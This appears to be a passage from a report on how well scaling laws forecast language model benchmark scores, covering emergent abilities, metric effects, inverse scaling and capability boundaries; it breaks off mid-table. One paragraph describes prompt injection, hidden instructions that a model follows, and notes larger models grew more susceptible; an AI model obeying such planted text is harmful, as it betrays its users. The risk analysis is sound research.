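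Forecasting a mark requires predicting the shares of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. A correct answer with more than half of the total always wins. One with 40% wins if the three wrong answers have 20% each, but loses if a single wrong answer has the remaining 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, a finer scoring rule that adds up the squared gaps between the model's shares and the ideal ones (100% for the correct answer and 0% for the others). It gives partial credit, but it also depends on the wrong answers, and it did not restore the lost correlation.

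The probability of the wrong answers tends to rise with that of the correct one, perhaps because larger models are better at recognising plausible answers. This pattern is of some use to a forecaster, but for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude.

All of this concerns single questions, but a test score is an average over many. The average can be smooth even if many individual marks are erratic, as OpenAI noticed with HumanEval. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these fluctuations don't simply cancel. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the mark changes only if one of the two was close to overtaking the correct answer, so the effect on the average depends on how many questions are that close. This seems right, but it shows only that average accuracy needs its own curve, and Krajewski and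 colleagues' results suggest that such a curve often exists. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how much accounting for the wrong answers would improve forecasts.

### Tests without a clear trend

Some test scores have no usable curve, even when averaged over many questions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined Gadre and colleagues' data for all 46 tests, including those left out of the original forecasts. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale (inverse scaling), rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

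The 39% depends on which tests are in the collection and how large the models are, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. None of these models had more than 6.9 billion parameters. A test can lack a trend because it is too hard for every model in the experiment, or because the models are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found an example of models being too similar when they compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a separate experiment by Magnusson and colleagues. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in Magnusson's results, where the models covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared across the wider range in Gadre's results.

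CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, showed the reverse pattern. Scores followed a clean curve in Magnusson's experiment but rose and fell in Gadre's. The two teams used different model designs and formatted the questions differently, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. The number of choices could well matter, because scores depend heavily on which wrong answers are offered. Neither team intended these differences to change the outcome, and a forecaster who knew only that the models were tested on CommonsenseQA would not have known which curve to expect.

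Lourie and colleagues call scaling laws for test scores unreliable under current practice, but allow that better methods of measuring and fitting might fix this, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

### Equal loss and equal ability

If loss determined test scores, two models with the same loss would have the same abilities, however their developers had built them. This is roughly true when the models learned from the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They related the loss on general text to the loss on test questions with the formula:

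L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E's are the lowest losses a model can reach on the two kinds of material with the given training text, and K and κ are constants that describe the curve.

They then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve. Changing the training text moved them a long way, and even removing duplicates from one collection moved them slightly. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually had little effect, as did changing the model's size, the length of the passages it read or the optimiser's settings. The most surprising result was that Mamba stayed almost on the same curve as Llama when both were trained on the same text, even though its architecture is very different from the transformers behind Llama and GPT.

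Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with the same training data and similar training losses will perform very similarly on downstream tests. A better architecture can reach a given loss with less compute, but at that loss it should predict the correct answers about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same data.

However, they measure performance by the loss on the correct answer, not by the share of questions a model gets right. Their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, yet their losses on its correct answers followed the formula as closely as on any other test. The result therefore covers only the part of the chain that Schaeffer and colleagues also found to be orderly, before the wrong answers are taken into account. Lourie and colleagues cite some evidence for actual scores too, from three earlier studies in which models with the same pretraining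 loss tended to do equally well on tests, even if they differed in size or amount of training text.

When models are trained on different texts, which of them scores higher at a given loss may depend on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on computer code. On HellaSwag, the two groups lay on the same curve when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked far better when it was measured on code.

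The likely reason is that a model has an unusually low loss on text that resembles its training data. RedPajama contains code and C4 is mostly ordinary web text, so a C4 model that matches a RedPajama model's loss on code is probably stronger overall. The same goes for a RedPajama model that matches a C4 model's loss on C4. Measuring both models' losses on the same text therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the result depends on the text, and nobody has a principled way to choose it.

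### Why some forecasts succeed

*Language models scale reliably* and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable* draw on the same data and mostly agree about them, despite their opposite titles. The first emphasises the average over chosen tests, while the second looks at tests one by one. Critics mainly object to the assumption that a curve found for one test, training text or team's setup will also hold for another.

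Averaging helps even within a single benchmark. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and Krajewski and colleagues checked how well a model's accuracy in each subject predicted its overall score. Accuracy in sociology accounted for 99% of the variation in the overall score, accuracy in abstract algebra for 52%, and accuracy in professional law for none of it. Even an excellent forecast of the overall score could therefore be almost useless for predicting accuracy in professional law.

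A forecast's accuracy also depends on how far it extrapolates and how many models it is based on. On HellaSwag, Gadre and colleagues' forecasts missed by 26–82% of the true error rate, while Krajewski and colleagues' missed by 3.0 points at an accuracy of about 80%, or roughly 15% of the error rate. Gadre and colleagues extrapolated from six models to more than 20 times the compute of the largest. Krajewski and colleagues used dozens of models and extrapolated no further than 6.7 times. The training data also differed, so distance may not explain the whole gap, but Gadre and colleagues' own experiment without the 1.4-billion-parameter model also suggests that distance matters.

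The forecasts for Llama 3 and GPT-4 seem to contradict this, since they extrapolated over more than a thousandfold increase in compute. But both teams controlled the recipe, could train as many small models as they wanted, and chose the test and the measure themselves. OpenAI has said that building a training system that scaled predictably was a large focus of the GPT-4 project. Developers also decide which forecasts to publish, and two published forecasts, each for one benchmark, are weak evidence of how often such long extrapolations fail.

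Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that each test has a minimum compute below which forecasts become unreliable, and that this minimum was much higher for the two-step method. They reported only average errors, not a range in which a new model's score should fall, so a developer using their law to decide whether a model would stay below some dangerous level of ability would not know how much margin to leave.

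Finally, these experiments test models straight after pretraining. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later stages, such as instruction tuning, can change test scores in ways their law does not capture. Llama 3.1 405B's gain on MMLU-Pro after post-training was about twice the law's largest average prediction error on any of their 12 benchmarks.

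## Emergent abilities and the claim that they come from the metric

On some tests, small models score no better than chance, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that larger models can gain abilities on such tests that nobody could have predicted from the smaller ones. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against compute, the score stays near chance and then rises steeply.

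The table gives some of their examples, with the training compute of the smallest model that succeeded:

| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on math word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
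| Beating chance on MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. Even the highest of these figures is only about a fifteenth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The figures are also upper limits, because each model family has only a few sizes. GPT-3 has no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the ability to add 4-digit numbers could have appeared anywhere between 2.3 × 10²² and 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

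Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve at a larger scale. On the Word in Context test, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and OpenAI suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, which has the same basic design, by scaling it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

The compute at which an ability appears also differs between model families. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and LaMDA's at about 10²³. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it took less compute to train than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

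### How a metric can create a jump

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look like a jump.

Suppose a model's loss on the correct answers falls smoothly with scale. The probability p that it gets a given token right is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly too. But many tests use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has n tokens and errors are independent, the chance of that is:

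exact-match rate ≈ pⁿ

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match rate | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 adds half a percentage point to the exact-match rate, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points. The expected number of wrong tokens, n(1 − p), falls by one in both cases. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar measure, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer.

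A small test set makes the jump look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of scoring zero and seeming to lack the ability altogether. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right. Gaps between model sizes also make the jump look sharper. If a family has no model with a per-token accuracy between 0.70 and 0.95, its exact-match rate goes from 3% to 60% in a single step.

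Multiple-choice scoring can also produce jumps, because the probability of the correct answer may rise for a long time before it exceeds the probability of each wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. But they thought the metric didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on tests that don't require a long answer.

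### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, which have 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On longer answers, exact-match scores jumped suddenly with scale, while edit-distance scores for the same answers improved steadily. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that exact-match rates fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pⁿ predicts. These results fit the theory well, but a curve through only four points can miss much of the true shape, especially when the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next.

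They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the original examples. Its creators had devised a score for suddenness:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step)

The emergence score is negative if the lowest result comes from a larger model than the highest. Suppose five models of increasing size score 25, 26, 25, 27 and 60. The range is 35 and the typical step is about 1.6, so the emergence score is 22. If the scores had risen steadily through 25, 34, 43, 51 and 60, the emergence score would be 4.

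By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any possible emergence. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, which makes it less likely that the figure is high only because most tasks use one of these two metrics. Rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which gives partial credit, made the jumps disappear.

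Some of the jumps may also be due to chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations to search (the paper's figure is about a million), and a few would probably appear to show a sudden jump by chance alone.

They also created jumps on purpose in image models, which they chose because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities there. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed the same effect when they got credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly.

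These experiments prove that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that this is how the jumps in language models came about. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they say explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### A threshold that survives smoother metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports two benchmarks on which a smoother metric did not remove the jump, so the metric is not the whole explanation.

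"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) compares scores on 12 benchmarks with pretraining loss instead of compute. It covers more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the math problems of GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. On these, models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

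Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score, and the improvement below the threshold appeared on both measures. The Brier score, where lower is better, had also been improving before the threshold. That doesn't necessarily show hidden progress, because the score can improve when a model that is guessing just becomes less confident. On a question with four choices, a model that puts all its probability on one choice at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every choice 25% has a score of 0.75.

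Past the threshold, scores climb gradually rather than jumping, but the start of the climb is still hard to forecast. Du's team trained 28 of the models on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of these stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks. Someone with only those models could not have told whether scores would rise, or where the rise would start.

The figure of 2.2 is of little use for other models, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. Du and colleagues did find that Meta's original LLaMA models mostly followed a single curve of score against loss, but they checked this on six question-answering and common-sense tests, not on the four benchmarks with a threshold.

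### Learning how to take the test

A model may also fail a test because it has not learned the format. Each MMLU question lists four answers, and the model has to pick one. A model that can answer the question without the list may still be bad at picking from it.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models (models without post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 math problems before retesting it on GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.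 They concluded that the newer models had scored higher mainly because they had seen more material resembling the tests during pretraining.

Practice also changed where emergence occurred. To locate it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a line that stays flat up to some amount of compute and then rises:

score = chance + α × max(0, log C − c)

C is pretraining compute, α is the slope, and c is the logarithm of the compute at which scores leave chance. For the older models on MMLU, they found:

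| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance (FLOP) | Variation explained by a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The point of emergence moved down 23-fold with almost no added compute. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the full set of practice questions three times takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.03% of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Two models could therefore have almost the same training compute and lie on opposite sides of the apparent threshold.

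Every model in Pythia, a family of open models, scored at chance on MMLU without practice, so scaling seemed to make no difference. After practice, the family followed much the same trend as Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. The larger Pythia models had evidently learned more than the smaller ones, but their original MMLU scores didn't show it.

Changing the format of the MMLU questions also made accuracy rise more smoothly with compute. The researchers left out the list of choices and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not remove the jump, so the format of the questions seems to matter more than the metric on MMLU.

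The same may be true of the threshold that Du and colleagues found, since MMLU and GSM8K are among their four benchmarks. But format can't fully explain the threshold. They presented RACE, a reading test, in much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, and scores on it improved from the start. They suspect that RACE is easier because the prompt includes a passage containing the answers.

For a forecaster, this is the most useful reply to the metric explanation because it offers a way to make better predictions. Small models trained specifically on the task show an earlier and cleaner trend than models tested without that training. This method requires knowing the task in advance and having suitable training data.

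### Runs that differ only by chance

A model's score at a given scale depends partly on chance, because training with a different random seed, the number that determines things such as the starting values of the parameters, gives a different model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared models that differed only in their seeds. On some tasks the results were bimodal, with one cluster of models that had learned the task and another of models that had not. A larger share of the models succeeded at greater scale.

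Suppose that a model scores 90% if it learns a task and 10% if it doesn't, and that the chance of learning it is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. Averaged over many random seeds, the scores rise steadily from 18% to 50% to 82%. But a developer normally trains only one model of each size. That developer has an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from 10% to 90%, which is equally likely to come at the medium or the large size. Two developers using identical methods could therefore report that the ability emerges at quite different sizes.

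Zhao and colleagues found that trends could be smooth or sudden, depending on the seeds, in multiple-choice questions, grammar, and artificial tasks that test whether a model can handle longer inputs than it was trained on. The two clusters remained when they measured results with a continuous loss, so coarse scoring had not created them. The clusters also first appeared at scales well below the one at which most seeds succeed, so a small model can occasionally have an ability that nearly all models of its size lack.

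This partly supports the smooth view, since the probability of success changes continuously with scale. But it is of limited use to a forecaster, who would need many training runs at each model size to estimate that probability and would still know only the odds that the next model succeeds.

### Scores that fall as models grow

Some scores get worse with scale, and a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks where this happens. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't cause the decline by itself, because pⁿ always rises when p rises. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven such tasks, scores rose again with large enough models.

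*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the paper on the contest, describes this pattern as consistent with distractor tasks, easier tasks that resemble the real one. For example, if models are asked to repeat a proverb with one word changed, a small model might fail at random, a medium-sized one might reliably give the familiar wording, and only a larger one would follow the instruction. A trend based on the small and medium models would then wrongly predict that larger models do worse.

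The reverse also happens with prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that a model is processing, hoping the model will follow it. Resistance to these attacks at first improved with model size, then worsened beyond a certain size. *Inverse Scaling* describes this as a weakness likely to keep growing with scale. A forecaster relying on the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to behave more safely.

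Prompting can also change the trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reports that with one worked example in the prompt, the trend became U-shaped or flat on every task that had shown inverse scaling.

### What a smooth curve gives a forecaster

The original claim was that abilities appear suddenly and that nobody can foresee them. The metric explanation accounts well for the suddenness, but it makes abilities foreseeable only if the forecaster knows in advance which smooth quantity to track and what level of it yields success.

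In arithmetic, a forecaster can measure per-token accuracy in small models, extend the curve, and raise the result to the power of the number of tokens in the answer. But a smooth measure does not always make the score predictable. Wei and colleagues had the loss on the correct answers for their six tasks and still could not predict from it when the scores would start to rise sharply. Open-ended tasks such as programming are even harder to forecast, because they have no single correct answer to compare with. The previous section's finding that only 39% of tests improved predictably as loss fell suggests that such difficulties are common.

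Predicting the exact-match rate on long tasks also requires a very precise forecast of per-token accuracy. If the forecast is 0.97 and the true value is 0.99, the exact-match rate for a ten-token answer is 0.90 instead of the predicted 0.74. For a 100-token answer, it is 0.37 instead of 0.05. These rates are approximate because pⁿ assumes that token errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not.

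Another problem with treating the jump as an illusion is that harm often depends on completing a whole task, and then the coarse metric is the one that matters. For example, a ten-step attack on a computer system must work from start to finish. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Smooth improvement at each step has turned probable failure into probable success. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this when they say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences.

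The exact-match curve can also make the jump seem further away than it is. A skilled attacker may be able to fix the one step that fails, and an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked can try again. At a per-step accuracy of 0.70, the chance of success is 3% for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 25%. At 0.80, these chances are 11% and 68%. With ten attempts, the rise is just as steep but comes at a lower level of ability. A near-zero score from testing a model once per task therefore doesn't show that the model is far from being useful to an attacker.

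### The debate in 2025 and 2026

The choice of metric is one of several causes of jumps. Quanta Magazine reported early on that other scientists did not think the metric explanation fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and the later experiments support their view. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) conclude in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that other discontinuities persist, including the split between random seeds.

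Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergence" means. Berti and colleagues argue that a sudden rise on a benchmark is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as physicists understand it. Following Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they look for a mechanism inside the network that is simple enough to explain the ability without reference to all the parameters. Researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a few abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei listed have not been tested by this standard.

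The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss the point, because the abilities arise from the interaction of very many simple parts, as in other complex systems. He may be right about the nature of neural networks, but his argument is of little use to a forecaster, because an ability could be emergent in his sense and still improve along a smooth, predictable curve.

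*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task requires, meaning which earlier tokens to draw on. The largest of these models has about a thousandth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. How much chance matters at that size is unknown, and few developers could afford to train ten such models to find out.

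## How much models of equal compute differ

Most of the evidence so far comes from models built in the same way. Developers each choose their own training text, architecture and post-training, and across developers, compute predicts a particular model's score poorly. It better predicts the score that few models with the same compute exceed.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen pooled public models from different families and related their benchmark scores to their training compute. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), compute predicted the aggregate score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues found the same contrast among models trained with a single recipe.

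### One general score, many efficiencies

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number can describe much of the difference between them. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured how much, using the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first combination was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%.

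This general score rises steadily with compute inside each family:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the general score and C is training compute. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between model families. Within a family, the line explained more than 90% of the variation in S.

θ and ν are unknown until someone has tested several models of the family. If two families both gain 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, but one is 5 points ahead at equal compute, the developer of the better family can reach any given score with 10^(−0.5), or about 32%, of the compute the other developer needs. An outsider who knows only C can't tell which family a new model resembles.

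Ruan and colleagues therefore used the general score instead of compute as a common scale. This worked well. For example, they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. But the method needs benchmark results as input, so it can't replace them.

### A boundary instead of an average

A regulator may only need to know the capability boundary, the score that nearly all models of a given compute stay below. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this boundary from about 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on the same tests. They also tested about 2,400 more models themselves, with releases up to March 2026.

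Their compute figures cover only the base model's pretraining, and many entries are modified versions of the same base model. Versions of Llama 3 8B alone make up 633 of the leaderboard entries. They all have the same pretraining compute, so it can't explain any of the differences between them.

The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The curve starts from a floor of y₀ and levels off at y₀ + H, while a and b determine where it rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues did not allow b to be negative, so the fitted boundary cannot fall as compute grows.

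An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores. To get a curve near the top, they used a penalty called the pinball loss, in a slightly smoothed form. A model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and a model below adds only 0.02 times its distance. One model 10 points above therefore counts as much as 49 models 10 points below. Raising the curve a little reduces the penalty for the models above it and increases the penalty for those below. The two effects cancel when 2% of the models are above the curve:

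0.98 × 2% = 0.02 × 98%

Tracing the best score at each level of compute instead would favor levels with more models, since the best of 600 models will usually beat the best of 10 even if both groups are equally good on average. The best score can also be a fluke. One modified version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name begins with "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The next-best scores among models built on the same base were 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, though they mention overfitting to benchmarks and leaked test questions as possible reasons for such spikes.

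### Where models fall below the boundary

The table below compares the boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP with four models that used slightly less compute. The models' scores are percentages from the leaderboard data that Pimpale and colleagues published, and the compute figures follow from C ≈ 6ND.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro | MuSR | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 8.4 × 10²³ | 50 | 30 | 24 | 37 | 26 |
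| DeepSeek LLM 67B Chat | 8.0 × 10²³ | 56 | 52 | 39 | 51 | 32 |
| Yi-1.5 34B Chat | 7.3 × 10²³ | 61 | 61 | 45 | 43 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.2 × 10²³ | 79 | 51 | 38 | 39 | 27 |
| Capability boundary | 10²⁴ | 83 | 70 | 56 | 54 | 42 |

(IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MuSR tests reasoning in several steps. On the hardest MATH problems, known as Level 5, the boundary is 54%.)

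Llama 2 70B used the most compute of the four models and has the lowest score on all five tests. On BBH it scores 31 points lower than Yi-1.5 34B. No model is best on every test. Llama 3.1 8B is far ahead at following instructions but close to the bottom on GPQA.

All four models score below the boundary on every test, as expected if only 2% of models exceed it. The boundary is therefore consistent with almost any lower score. On GPQA, guessing gives about 25% and the boundary is 42%, so a score below the boundary could reflect anything from no measurable knowledge to the best that models of this compute usually achieve.

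A developer can get a poor model from a given amount of compute in many ways, such as using weak data, splitting the compute badly between parameters and tokens, or post-training carelessly. To get a model above the boundary, a developer needs methods that nearly all others lack, or must train for the test. Compute therefore predicts the upper limit of a model's score better than the score itself. Zhang and colleagues found that even among official pretrained models, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less, but that the upper edge of post-trained models' scores rose much more consistently with compute.

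### How well the boundary holds for newer models

To test the boundary, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. For example, if 95% of the newer models fell at or below a boundary meant to cover 98%, the calibration error was 3 percentage points.

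They compared the S-curve with three alternatives:

| Type of boundary | Average calibration error on the next period |
|---|---|
| One flat line that ignores compute | 3.6 points |
| A separate flat line for each range of compute | 2.8 points |
| A more flexible rising curve | 2.4 points |
| S-curve | 2.2 points |

Taking compute into account reduced the calibration error by about two fifths. The gain may seem small because calibration error is a lenient test of a flat line, which ignores compute. A flat line high enough for the strong models is far above nearly all the weak ones, so it covers about 100% of them. That counts as an error of only 2 points, even though the line is almost useless for predicting what weak models can do. On the pinball loss, which also penalises a line for being too high, the S-curve was about 21% better than the flat line.

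Coverage can't be more than 2 points too high, so an average error of 2.2 points means that it was too low by at least 2.2 points in some cases. In those cases, more than 4% of the newer models exceeded the boundary, compared with the intended 2%.

These failures were concentrated in two of the six tests. On the hardest MATH problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest comparison. On the other four, BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, coverage stayed within 2 points of the target in every period. For the models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves, the leaderboard boundaries also held on most tests, but several newer models exceeded the one for mathematics.

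The comparisons also covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so they don't show whether the curve can be extended to larger models. The most heavily trained base models with at least ten versions on the leaderboard are Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of each at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

Less data is available for larger models. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to public results for frontier models and found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond, but not on the hardest MATH problems or a mock version of AIME, a mathematics competition.

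### A moving boundary in mathematics

How far a boundary can move is clearest when size is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues fitted a second formula, in which the boundary depends on a model's number of parameters and its release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it gives these boundaries:

| Benchmark | Start of the data | End of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

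Small models went from failing almost all the hard mathematics problems to solving almost all of them. They also improved on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, but the larger models kept a clear lead there.

Some of the rise may reflect more compute per parameter, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text. Training a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP on 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 2 13B, and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 15 trillion, the amount used for Llama 3.1 8B. The extra compute is unlikely to explain most of the rise, since the mathematics boundary also moved when Zhang's team plotted it against compute.

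The 54% boundary for MATH at 10²⁴ FLOP comes from a fit to all the leaderboard periods together. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 12.8 trillion tokens would use that much compute. If the model reached the later boundary of 94%, it would score 40 points above the pooled one. Someone who used the pooled boundary to exempt models from scrutiny would have badly underestimated their mathematical ability, but would have been about right on MMLU-Pro.

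Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new training recipe or architecture could raise the boundary at a given compute. Researchers would then find that too many models in the next period exceeded the old boundary, and would fit a new one. They could do this only after the stronger models were released and tested.

Testing only a subset of the models recovered nearly the same boundary at about 20% of the cost of testing them all, assuming that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its size. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% of the cost was enough. The models in the subset were chosen to be spread across the range of compute and to be most informative about the curve's shape.

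A boundary can also stop depending on compute when a test becomes too easy or its questions leak into training text. By the third of four periods, more compute made little or no difference to the boundary on any of the leaderboard's six older tests except MMLU. Larger models may still be improving when the curve is flat, because a test that most models have mastered can't measure further improvement.

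The six newer tests also overlap in what they measure. Like Ruan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues looked for the main combinations of scores. The first three accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the first, the general score, rose clearly with compute. Among models with the same general score, compute is apparently little help in predicting a model's particular strengths.

### Compute against other predictors

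Another way to judge compute is to compare it with other information an outsider might have. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models from the same leaderboard, using four predictors:

- training compute;
- release date;
- the general score, calculated as in Ruan and colleagues' work but without the benchmark to be predicted;
- Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

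For models trained on unusually large amounts of text, they first used Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to replace each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same loss. This removes one source of error in raw compute figures, but it requires knowing each model's parameter and token counts.

They then sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted an S-curve to the first and predicted the second, fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The root-mean-square errors, averaged over six benchmarks, were:

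| Predictor | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General score | 6.8 |
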